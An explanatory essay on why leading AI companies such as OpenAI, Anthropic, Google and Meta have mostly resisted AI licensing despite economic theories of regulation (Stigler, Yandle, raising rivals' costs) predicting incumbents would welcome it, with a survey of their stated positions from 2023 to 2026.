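# Why leading AI companies oppose licensing that economic theory says would protect them

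## What is the puzzle about AI companies and licensing?

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and since 2023 governments, researchers and the companies themselves have argued over how much control the state should have over them. One of the strictest proposals is licensing, also called pre-approval, which makes it unlawful to train or release a covered model until a public authority gives permission. The United States already requires this kind of approval for new medicines and new types of aircraft. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed design for an AI licence based on the aircraft process, in which the developer runs experiments on the model and the regulator decides whether the results demonstrate safety.

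Such a rule would bind frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, but it might also protect them. Economists, including George Stigler and Bruce Yandle, have long argued that established firms welcome rules that keep competitors out. Two AI companies once seemed to fit the theory. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for an agency to license powerful models, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar proposal, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). Yet OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give federal testers no power to approve or block a release, and most leading developers have at some point resisted licensing.

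### The argument and where it can fail

Written out with its premises, the puzzle looks like this:

1. Incumbents, the firms already established in a market, gain from entry barriers.
2. Licensing is an entry barrier.
3. The leading AI companies are incumbents.
4. Companies favour rules from which they gain.
5. So the leading AI companies should favour licensing.
6. Yet most of them have resisted it.

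An entry barrier is a cost or prohibition that burdens new competitors more than incumbents. An entrant is a firm trying to enter a market or catch up with its leaders. Economic theory suggests that licensing would protect leading AI companies from entrants, so we would expect those companies to support it, but they have mostly resisted it. Either a premise of this argument is false or needs qualification, or "resisted" is too crude a description of what the companies have done.

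Incumbents gain from entry barriers if nothing else changes, but a licence also brings paperwork, delay and possible refusals to allow a release. An incumbent comes out ahead only if the gain from weaker competition exceeds these costs. Delay may be expensive. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who was about to join OpenAI when he wrote Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, argues that developers recoup a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Ball gives no figures, and the loss would presumably be smaller if every rival had to wait as long.

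Licensing looks like an entry barrier almost by definition. The Brookings essay, by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, describes a licence as "an act of exclusion" that enriches incumbents. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff needed for a complex certification process, while start-ups mostly do not. But licensing doesn't protect incumbents if competitors can avoid it. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so that others can run and modify the models. The former chairman expects "pirate AI" to grow from such models, much as pirate radio stations broadcast without a licence, because a free model that is good enough for the job competes with a licensed one.

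The strength of the barrier also depends on the coverage threshold, the level of computing power, revenue or spending above which a rule applies to a developer or model. As a stopgap, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) suggests a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to train a model. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a lower figure, 10²⁵, but would cover only companies that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Neither company proposed its threshold for a licence. If a licence did use Anthropic's, a start-up with $100 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget could train a model of any size without one, while large companies would have to wait for permission. The start-up would face the barrier only once it had grown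 into a serious competitor.

Whether the leading AI companies are incumbents depends on the comparison. Next to a start-up, all of them are. Next to the current leader, a large company whose models trail is closer to an entrant, and a rule that made catching up slower would hurt it. The companies also make money from their models in different ways:

- OpenAI sells subscriptions to its chatbot ChatGPT and charges businesses and software developers for access to its models.
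- Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and developers who pay to use its Claude models.
- Google builds its Gemini models into search and other services that advertising pays for, and sells access to them through its cloud business.
- Meta lives on advertising in Facebook, Instagram and its other services, and uses models largely to improve them.
- Microsoft sells AI assistants inside its office software and rents out models, including OpenAI's, through its cloud.
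- xAI, which Elon Musk founded, sells subscriptions to the chatbot Grok and access to the models behind it.

If a licence took a month to obtain, a company that sells model access would lose a month of sales from the new model, while Meta would keep selling advertisements. But by early 2024 Meta had built its strategy around giving its Llama models away, as the Brookings essay notes, and a licence that forbade publishing the weights would have directly undermined that strategy.

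The premise that companies favour what profits them is usually unstated, and it is open to doubt. Executives misjudge their interests, and some may also care about safety or small government for reasons unrelated to revenue.

### A scale of instruments

The word "resisted" needs the most care, because companies rarely face a plain choice between licensing and no rules at all. The instruments under discussion run roughly from light to heavy:

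- **Transparency duties** oblige a developer to publish how it assesses and limits risks. California, New York and Illinois have enacted them, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out.
- **Incident reporting** obliges a developer to tell the government when something goes seriously wrong. Anthropic proposes a deadline of 15 days after discovery.
- **Certification** is a statement by the developer or an outside assessor that a model meets a standard, with no official permission needed. Google proposes that developers attest to an industry-funded body, before a major release, that they have followed their own published safety rules.
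- **Mandatory outside audit** puts an independent examiner inside the company's procedures. OpenAI would have large frontier developers hire one every year.
- **Release-blocking power** lets an agency or a court stop or reverse a release that is otherwise lawful without permission. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would give one to the Commerce Secretary, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report.
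- **Approval before release** forbids release until the authority agrees. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require it for advanced models.
- **Approval before training** forbids even building the model without consent. In the *Certified Safe* design, a developer planning a very large training run would first need a "Training Authorization", and later a second approval to deploy the result.

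Only requirements for approval before training or before release count as licensing. A power to block releases can look almost the same, since either arrangement lets the government keep a dangerous model off the market. But under licensing, a developer may not release a model until an official approves it, so an overstretched agency holds models back. If the agency only had a blocking power, it would let those models through, because developers may release them unless an official intervenes.

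In June 2026, OpenAI's position is that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, should evaluate the most capable models before public release, and that this evaluation should eventually be compulsory. CAISI could recommend changes but could not forbid anything, and if it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Someone who thinks official tests are useful but official delays are harmful can consistently support this proposal and oppose a licence.

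Other companies take different positions on the scale. Anthropic wants government to be able to block or deter dangerous releases, and it offers lawmakers options for limiting that power. The agency might have to go to court, or might be allowed to act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation, and not on its own view of the risk. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the companies, not including xAI, and places Meta at the far end. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects pre-release review and would instead lend the government models and technical staff while the models are still being trained. The only outright licensing plan in the comparison is Microsoft's, from 2023, which covers both the release of models and the data centres that train them.

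Even a single company's position on licensing can be hard to classify. Google's policy paper relies on attestation and audits. A month later, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body whose voluntary reviews could, according to Axios, become mandatory rules for market access. If a public authority enforced those rules before release, they would amount to a licence.

These positions are all coherent, but that is a minimal standard. Companies may stop supporting regulation at the point where it starts to cost them money.

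Official practice can also depart from the text of a rule. On June 2, 2026, the White House issued an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to certain advanced models before release, for a review of up to 30 days. *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, points out that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. According to Ball, by the end of the month the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few US companies at the government's request. Ball considers this effectively licensing. So does the Center for American Progress, a think tank that usually opposes the Trump administration, which notes that Congress had not explicitly authorized it.

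The arrangement was not licensing as defined here, because no statute required permission before release. The Next Web (2026) reported that one senior AI executive described it as a "de facto European-style licensing regime", while Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade body, wanted a formal process instead of one-off decisions. These complaints may not be objections to licensing itself, since an executive could oppose improvised permission but accept a licence with published criteria.

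Support for a rule can be as hard to interpret as opposition, partly because of preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal law on the same subject. A company might accept a federal rule it dislikes to escape state rules it dislikes more. OpenAI asks Congress to build on the California, New York and Illinois laws and then displace state laws on the same frontier risks. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal regime at least matched the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and then only for the specific functions that Congress took over. In Congress, a mid-2026 discussion draft called the Great American AI Act contained a three-year preemption clause, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the three main frontier bills of December 2026 would leave stronger state laws standing, as Hashim and colleagues report.

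### Why the answer matters

Lawmakers considering a bill such as the MONITOR Act have to decide how much to trust AI companies' objections to licensing, which can be interpreted in opposite ways. A defender can argue that a company seeking protection from competitors would hardly oppose licensing, so its stated worries about slow officials and lost innovation must be honest. A critic can argue that the company opposes licensing out of greed, because it wants to keep releasing and selling models without anyone being able to stop it.

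Companies that ask for licensing are also suspected of acting in their own interest. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* treats Altman's 2023 licensing proposal as an attempt to build a "regulatory moat" around OpenAI. Wei et al. (2024), who interviewed 17 experts about corporate influence on US AI policy, note that worries about regulatory capture (regulation made or run to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense) are common in AI governance research, testimony to legislators and press coverage.

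But refusing a licence and asking for one cannot both be evidence of greed, at least when the licence and the circumstances are the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 out of 100 companies that care only about profit would resist a particular licence, and that 60 out of 100 companies with honest objections to regulation or honest fears about safety would do so. Resistance would then be slight evidence of greed. Accepting the licence would be evidence of honesty, because 40 of the honest companies would accept it, compared with 20 of the profit-seekers. If the two resistance figures were swapped, both conclusions would reverse. Interpreting a company's resistance therefore requires first working out how a company that cared only about profit would respond to that particular licence.

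## Why does economic theory expect established firms to welcome entry barriers?

A company that cared only about profit would consider a licence's effect on its rivals as well as on itself. Before the 1960s, few economists studied regulation this way. Most assumed that governments regulated to correct market failures, above all where a single electricity or telephone company could otherwise charge whatever it liked.

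Doubts grew after 1962, when George Stigler and Claire Friedland found a gap of less than 5 percent between electricity prices in American states that regulated their utilities and prices in states that did not. If regulators were not lowering prices, it was unclear whom they were serving. But Sam Peltzman, Stigler's student and later his colleague, wrote in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that a coding error and the wrong kind of logarithm had shrunk the estimate. Correct coding implied that regulation cut prices by about a quarter, though the result was still statistically weak.

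A 1972 survey of economic research on many other industries found that regulating a monopoly changed little, but regulating an industry that would otherwise have been competitive typically raised prices and created rents. Rents are profits above what firms would earn under open competition.

### Stigler's market for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries buy. The state sells its power to coerce. It can take money through taxes and forbid people to trade, and no private company can lawfully do either.

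An industry can ask the state for cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or official price-fixing. Established firms have reason to prefer entry barriers to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share of it, while a barrier keeps the benefit with existing firms. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been equally content with $2.5 billion in cash, but existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refinery.

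Stigler therefore proposed that every industry or occupation with enough political power "will seek to control entry", and that regulation will often slow the growth of young firms too. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The federal deposit insurer had used its power over new banks to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 percent. In interstate trucking, the number of operating carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959, although freight volume grew immensely and applications for new certificates later ran at more than 5,000 a year. These figures show that agencies kept entrants out, but not that established firms had asked them to.

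Stigler also had to explain why a democracy would supply such rules, since he thought voters would have rejected the oil quota in a direct and informed vote. Voters almost never get to vote on a single policy. They elect representatives who decide hundreds of questions, and they have little reason to study any one of them. The quota's $5 billion cost came to about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans, while a refiner had millions at stake.

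Even consumers who understand the quota face the free-rider problem. Each would benefit from a successful campaign against it without contributing, so few contribute. A handful of large firms can organise more easily. They can also supply the votes and resources a political party needs, through campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. A representative who turns down ten large industries will face ten efforts to elect someone more obliging, and can't count on the gratitude of voters who have each saved a few dollars.

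Small groups with large stakes in a policy tend to beat large groups with small stakes, though the smallest industries lack the resources to win political support. Stigler conjectured that a more concentrated industry could invest more in its campaign for legislation. The few frontier AI developers form a more concentrated industry than truckers or barbers do.

### Trucks, barbers and embalmers

Stigler tested the theory on two kinds of state law. One kind limited the size and weight of trucks, and every state had such limits. By 1930, trucks carried about 4 percent of freight between American cities, and the railroads wanted to hold them back. Stigler reasoned that if the limits reflected economic interests, states where many farmers owned trucks would allow heavier ones. So would states where the average railroad haul was long, because trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances.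 He also expected higher limits in states with good roads.

Across the states, all three relationships ran in the expected direction. The three factors together accounted for about half of the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks, although road quality was not statistically significant for six-wheel trucks. The rules in Texas and Louisiana plainly protected the railroads. They allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but half that if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

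The other test concerned occupational licensing, which resembles the AI proposals more closely because practising without a licence is a crime. Stigler tested whether states had licensed 11 occupations earlier where their members were more numerous and more concentrated in cities, and so presumably better organised. Only nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, all nine in the expected direction. The two factors explained a third of the variation in licensing dates for veterinarians and less than 1 percent for embalmers. Stigler called the results "not robust" and blamed crude data.

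Stigler's comparison between occupations gave the theory slightly more support, which he described as a "modicum." Members of licensed professions had higher incomes and were less likely to work for businesses, which would have had a reason to oppose licensing.

The patterns Stigler did find also have a rival explanation. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that states with long railroad hauls may have had fewer people per square mile, which would make heavy trucks less dangerous. Licensing may likewise have come first to places with many practitioners and large cities because customers there needed more protection from bad practitioners. Stigler's regressions cannot separate these explanations from his own. They also measure what the law required or when it arrived, not which firms lobbied for it.

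### The costs Stigler put on the other side

Stigler wrote that some regulation may be "thrust upon" an industry, and gave the example of heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. He considered such burdens exceptional. He also named three ways in which even a favourable rule disadvantages an industry, and these are more important for the puzzle about AI companies.

Political control of an industry shifts influence from large firms to small ones. In an open market, a firm's influence depends on its share of output, but politicians also consider the political strength of small firms. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily oil consumption and the largest only 3.8 percent. A leading company might therefore help to build a protective system that benefits its smallest competitors most.

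Official procedure is slow. Stigler cited Robert Gerwig's finding that the expense and delay of federal reviews made natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state.

Regulation also gives outsiders a say in the industry's decisions. Television companies would have earned more if the government had not spread channels across many small communities, and railroads had to fight local interests before they could abandon an unprofitable line.

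Stigler thought firms would weigh the gains and costs of regulation before deciding whether it was worthwhile, so a company that opposes a licence does not necessarily contradict his theory. But because the theory allows for both support and opposition, it predicts little about a particular company until someone estimates those gains and costs.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler explained why firms might want protection, but a politician can hardly defend a law by saying it enriches refiners. Bruce Yandle, an economist who began reviewing proposed federal regulations in 1976, noticed how this problem gets solved. He had expected companies to welcome help removing costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalls that industry representatives did not always oppose the rules and sometimes feared that the reviewers would get rid of them.

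The title comes from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them too, because the laws shut down their legal competitors for the day. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argues that lasting social regulation needs both Baptists and bootleggers. The Baptists supply a public reason that politicians can repeat, while the bootleggers supply money and political effort, funded by the profits they expect. After the law passes, the Baptists also help the bootleggers by watching for bars that open illegally.

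The two groups support the same law but want different results from it. If the law also banned drinking on Sundays, it might please the Baptists, but the bootleggers would lose their best day of business. For this reason, Yandle expects profit-seeking supporters to care most about the details of a rule. In 1977, Congress required all new coal-fired power plants, even those burning relatively clean coal, to install costly scrubbers, which clean the smoke from burning coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, because power companies now had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the west. A simple limit on emissions would have preserved western coal's advantage. Environmental rules also tended to set stricter limits for new plants than for existing ones, which protected the owners of the old plants.

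Nobody in such a coalition has to lie, because the Baptists believe what they say and the bootleggers can keep quiet. The two groups don't have to meet, or even know about each other, as long as they push politicians towards the same law. In the early 1990s, efforts to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to loggers. Environmentalists could have supported the closures without thinking about lumber prices. Those prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser, a timber company with its own forests, earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81 percent more than a year earlier.

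Weyerhaeuser did know what was going on, and it employed biologists to look for owls on land it didn't own. Some companies go further and adopt their allies' moral argument. When Congress considered cutting the subsidy for corn ethanol in the late 1990s, corn growers began to praise ethanol for its effect on global warming. So a company that would profit from a rule may or may not believe its own case for it, and the profit is no evidence of whether its allies believe theirs.

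Yandle's evidence consists of cases he chose because they fit the theory. He writes that once people know the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to be "everywhere", which is as much a reason for caution as a point in the theory's favour. Measuring how often companies support rules that would protect them would also require counting the companies that opposed such rules.

### Raising rivals' costs

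A firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gave this idea its standard form and compared it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals go bankrupt and hopes to recover the money later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't need to sell at a loss or drive them out of business. Rivals sell less when their costs rise, so the large firm can immediately raise its price or its market share. Government rules can have this effect. For example, a compulsory product standard may shut out competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

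Suppose a rule costs every firm in a market $5 million a year. A firm that sells 10 million units a year pays $0.50 a unit, and a firm that sells 1 million pays $5. If the market price then rises by $2 and the large firm's sales hold steady, it takes in an extra $20 million a year and is $15 million better off after paying for the rule.

The price rises because the new cost drives some small firms out of the market. Suppose each small firm used to make a profit of $3 a unit, and the new cost turns that into a loss of $2. Small firms start to close, supply shrinks and the price climbs. Once the price is $2 higher, the remaining small firms break even and the closures stop.

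Modest changes can turn the large firm's gain into a loss. Suppose it made $8 per unit before the rule, or $80 million a year.

| What happens after the rule | Large firm's yearly profit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Price rises by $2, sales hold | $95 million | +$15 million |
| Price rises by $0.50, sales hold | $80 million | none |
| Price rises by $2, sales fall to 8 million units | $75 million | −$5 million |
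| Price rises by $2, but waiting for approval costs two months of sales | $78.3 million | −$1.7 million |
| Price does not rise, because small rivals are exempt or avoid the rule | $75 million | −$5 million |

With a $2 price rise, the large firm can lose 15 percent of its customers and still break even, at sales of 8.5 million units. A two-month delay with no sales costs this firm about $16.7 million, more than three times the compliance bill.

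In general, Salop and Scheffman find that a cost-raising strategy pays if, at the firm's original output, it lifts the price the firm can charge by more than it lifts the firm's own average cost. Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals. For a small change in the rivals' costs, solving it gives

Δp = ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε ÷ ((1 − s) × η))

Δp is the rise in price, ΔMC is the rise in the small rivals' cost of making one more unit, and s is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities are ε and η. When the price rises by 1 percent, customers cut their purchases by ε percent and the rivals expand their output by η percent.

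If a dominant firm has 60 percent of the market and its rivals have η = 2, each extra dollar of rivals' costs raises the price by about 62 cents when customers have few alternatives to the product (ε = 0.5), but only about 29 cents when they can easily switch to something else (ε = 2). The same rule may therefore be profitable for the dominant firm in the first case but not in the second.

The formula deals with costs that grow with output, which Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* were the focus of the traditional theory. The $5 million in the example is a fixed cost, and so is much of the expense of a licence, such as lawyers and safety tests. A fixed cost doesn't make the next unit more expensive to produce, so a small firm that survives has no direct reason to charge more for it. Fixed costs raise the price only by driving some rivals out or discouraging new ones. If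 investors cover the cost for every small rival, the large firm gains nothing from the $5 million it pays.

One of the theory's inventors later stressed how hard it is to apply. In *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, Scheffman and Higgins agree that getting the government to exclude a competitor can be very cost-effective. But they warn that cost-raising strategies can, in theory, lower prices or even help the rivals they are meant to hurt.

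Scheffman had learned to check the facts first as a young economist at the Federal Trade Commission, when it was pursuing the major oil companies for allegedly squeezing independent petrol sellers. The companies' documents were full of worry about the independents and hints about how to shut them out. Yet the independents were gaining market share, largely because the majors were selling them surplus petrol. A firm may want to hurt a rival without being able to do so profitably, and the theory of raising rivals' costs is about when it can.

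### Politicians have more than one customer

In Stigler's account, regulation goes to the highest bidder, which is usually the industry. Peltzman revised this in 1976 with a formal model in which consumers also have some political weight. As Carrigan and Coglianese summarise it, a rational regulator looks for the outcome that earns the most support from all the groups involved, so the industry doesn't get everything it wants. A regulator that controls a price will usually allow one above the competitive level, which pleases producers, but below the level a monopolist would choose, because beyond some point a higher price loses more votes among customers than it gains among producers. Stigler eventually accepted this generalisation, according to Chicago Booth Review.

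An industry that asks for regulation may not get the version it wanted. In the worked example, Peltzman's politician might let the price rise by $0.50 instead of $2, and the large firm would then gain nothing.

Peltzman later distinguished between how regulation begins and how it operates, in an essay in Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022). He argues that industries often, and perhaps mostly, resist new regulation, but play a large part in shaping it once it exists. They resist it because companies and lobbyists spend years learning to work with existing institutions, and a new system makes that knowledge worthless.

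Peltzman had seen this himself in 1970 and 1971, when he sat on a government committee that wanted to let railroads and trucking companies compete more freely. The truckers and their union, which profited from the old rules, lobbied hard against the change. The railroads and the companies that shipped goods stood to gain from it but did not lobby for it. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee that most members had some truckers and a union branch in their district, and the plan failed. Ford revived it a few years later as president. Railroad bankruptcies and inflation had made the old system too expensive to keep, and Congress eventually enacted every item on the committee's list.

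The truckers behaved as Stigler would have predicted, but the railroads and shippers did not. A company may fail to ask for a rule that would enrich it simply because it knows how to operate under the current system.

Other critics object to Stigler's most quoted claim, that "as a rule" industries acquire regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, calls the claim false in the same collection. In 2014, for example, the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new vehicles. Carmakers fought the rule, which officials expected to cost more than $600 million a year. Sunstein would have objected much less if Stigler had written "in some important cases" instead of "as a rule".

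Cary Coglianese writes in ProMarket that Stigler treated "the industry" as one bloc, although its firms often want different things. He also notes that soon after Stigler's article appeared, the United States abolished much of the regulation that had protected airlines and truckers from competition, which is hard to explain with a theory of powerful incumbents.

Stigler later advised economists to infer a law's true purpose from who gained by it. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, replies that an honest, neutral regulator could favour older firms without meaning to. Because the regulator has seen more of their products, it is less uncertain about these firms and can reasonably approve their next product sooner. Established firms could therefore benefit from a licence they never requested. Carpenter and David Moss also argue that Stigler overlooked corrosive capture, which works by weakening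 regulation.

Carrigan and Coglianese defend Stigler by pointing out that he offered evidence from only a few areas and said outright that a large industry does not always get what it wants. They read his phrase "as a rule" as describing a general tendency. Peltzman calls the captured regulator of Stigler's 1971 account "overstated but highly provocative", as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on regulation* (2022). Even with these qualifications, the theory still implies that some firms, under some rules, have good reason to want a barrier.

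### When the prediction holds

A firm will favour a licence only if the licence burdens its rivals more than itself, by enough that the higher price outweighs its own costs and lost sales. Fixed costs and stricter standards for newcomers tend to have this effect. Exemptions for small firms and fees that rise with revenue have the opposite effect. Exempting existing products protects their owners only while those products stay in demand, which can be decades for a power plant but less than a year for some other products.

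The rivals must also be unable to avoid the rule. Stigler saw little point in restricting entry where nobody could enforce the restriction, as with domestic servants, or where customers had a substitute that nobody could control, such as car-pooling for bus passengers. If only one state licensed junior business executives and their salaries rose, employers would recruit in other states. Stigler found that occupations with a national market, such as engineers and college teachers, had no licensing or only partial licensing. A national licence has the same problem when customers can buy the product from abroad.

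Finally, the firm has to be able to predict or influence what the regulator will do. Suppose the regulator in the worked example may refuse approval. If it does, the large firm pays its $5 million and sells nothing that year. A 15 percent chance of refusal is enough to wipe out the expected gain of $15 million. Experience with an agency and lobbying can both lower that risk, but a new agency has no record from which to judge it. Changes in technology make prediction harder still. Yandle observed in 1983 that the rules that once protected regulated businesses can later restrict them, as happened to the telephone monopoly AT&T when microwave and satellite links opened markets that its regulated status barred it from entering.

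## What have the leading AI companies said and done about licensing?

In the spring of 2023, no American agency regulated AI models, and two leading companies, including OpenAI, asked for one that could grant and refuse licences. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI wanted a federal agency that could test models but not stop their release. Anthropic, meanwhile, moved toward supporting stronger government powers. In 2024 it asked California to give up powers to act against a developer before any harm occurred, but in 2026 it asked for a government power to block dangerous models.

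### Requests for a licence in 2023

Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In his written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he advised the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. Registration only requires a company to inform the government about a model, while licensing requires it to wait for approval. In the written testimony, Altman left the choice to Congress and did not propose an agency to run either system.

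Altman went further at the hearing. When Senator John Kennedy asked him what rules he would write, Altman first suggested a new agency that would license any project above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence.

Altman also wrote in his testimony that no developer can foresee every use and abuse of a model, so companies need to release models gradually and learn from what happens. This argument weighs against long waits before release, and OpenAI gave the same reason in 2026 for wanting limits on government evaluations.

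Six days after the hearing, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders published a post called *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. They did not quantify the threshold, so a start-up could not have known how close it could get to OpenAI's best model before needing permission.

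Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* later the same week. As Pielemeier and colleagues summarise the plan, a new regulator would license models and data centres, and outside testing would be tied to the licence instead of a separate system of audits. Microsoft also wanted developers to notify the government before large training runs, and operators of critical infrastructure to have "safety brakes" that could disengage a misbehaving AI system. The licences would have applied to Microsoft's own data centres, since it ran facilities of this kind and supplied OpenAI with computing power.

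Anthropic asked for something close to licensing that July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the same Senate subcommittee that new models should have to pass safety tests before public release, including tests by outside experts and government national-security specialists. If a public authority decided whether a model had passed, the rule would amount to licensing.

Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also helped to write *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors published in July 2023. The paper discusses licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, alongside giving a supervisory authority the power to punish violations. The employees' co-authorship shows that people inside these companies took licensing seriously, but it does not commit their employers to the paper's views.

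Other companies objected from the start, though to different things:

- **IBM** sent its chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, to the hearing where Altman spoke. She wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself. In September 2023, IBM told policymakers explicitly not to create a licensing regime, which it expected to strengthen a few large companies. IBM builds AI models but is not a frontier developer.
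- **Google** answered a Commerce Department consultation in June 2023 by recommending that existing regulators oversee AI in their own industries, with technical guidance from a central standards institute. It did not want a "Department of AI".
- **Meta's** chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive, and accused companies that asked for it of seeking regulatory capture.

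In its reply, Google objected to creating a new agency, though an existing one could in principle issue licences. But the regulators Google had in mind oversee particular industries such as medicine or banking, and none of them would have been an obvious choice to approve a general-purpose model. LeCun, a prominent employee of a company that was giving its models away, objected to requiring licences to train models.

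### The California bill of 2024

California's SB 1047 forced companies to take positions on specific requirements. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a catastrophe.

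SB 1047 would have made audits mandatory and let the attorney general sue a developer and ask a court to block a model's release. It was not a licensing bill, because nobody would have needed the state's permission to train or release a model.

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. The company argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Google and Meta also wrote letters opposing it. Meta was especially worried about open-weight models, because a developer that has published a model's parameters can't control what other people do with them.

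These letters are weak evidence of the companies' views on licensing. A company that dislikes the threat of a lawsuit would probably dislike needing official approval even more. But OpenAI objected largely to a single state acting alone, and that objection would not apply to a federal licence of the kind Altman had suggested the year before.

In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency and most enforcement that would take place before any harm, and instead hold developers responsible after a catastrophe if their safety plans had been inadequate. Legislators adopted many but not all of its suggestions. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain.

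Two years later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described these as "mixed feelings" and attributed them to Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy. When the company fixed a list of safety requirements for future models, unimportant items were likely to take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the largest risks turned out to be missing. Anthropic could revise its policy much more easily than a legislature could revise a law.

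That explanation fits the 2024 letters well but Amodei's 2023 testimony less well. He now writes that Anthropic concluded in 2023 and 2024 that transparency was "the right approach at that time", but in July 2023 he asked senators for tests that a model must pass.

Elon Musk wrote on X in August 2024 that it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill, which would also have covered his company xAI once its models grew large enough. He compared AI to other products that can endanger the public. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

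### Altman's return to the Senate

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified again, this time before the Senate Commerce Committee. He called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous" for the industry, according to Lima-Strong's (2025) summary, *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*. Senators also asked about a much lighter proposal, having the National Institute of Standards and Technology set AI standards. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Later he spoke in favour of "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

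The word "disastrous" has since become the usual evidence that OpenAI turned against licensing, but what Altman was rejecting is ambiguous. A requirement to vet systems before release could mean anything from a company's own tests to a government licence. Press accounts have generally taken him to mean government approval, in which case he was rejecting his own 2023 proposal. If he meant any legal duty to test, he was also rejecting a rule that OpenAI itself would propose 13 months later.

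The setting makes the remark harder to interpret as settled policy, because a witness who wanted to please the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had good reason to denounce rules that sounded European. Cruz opened the hearing by asking whether America would keep its tradition of entrepreneurial freedom or adopt "the command and control policies of Europe". Altman said that Cruz had inspired him to put aside his prepared remarks and that he didn't want to live in Europe either.

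Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sat beside him. Lima-Strong counts Smith among four executives who urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach. Smith argued that the race between the United States and China would depend above all on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. The two leaders had asked for licences on behalf of OpenAI and Microsoft two years earlier, but both now argued for light regulation.

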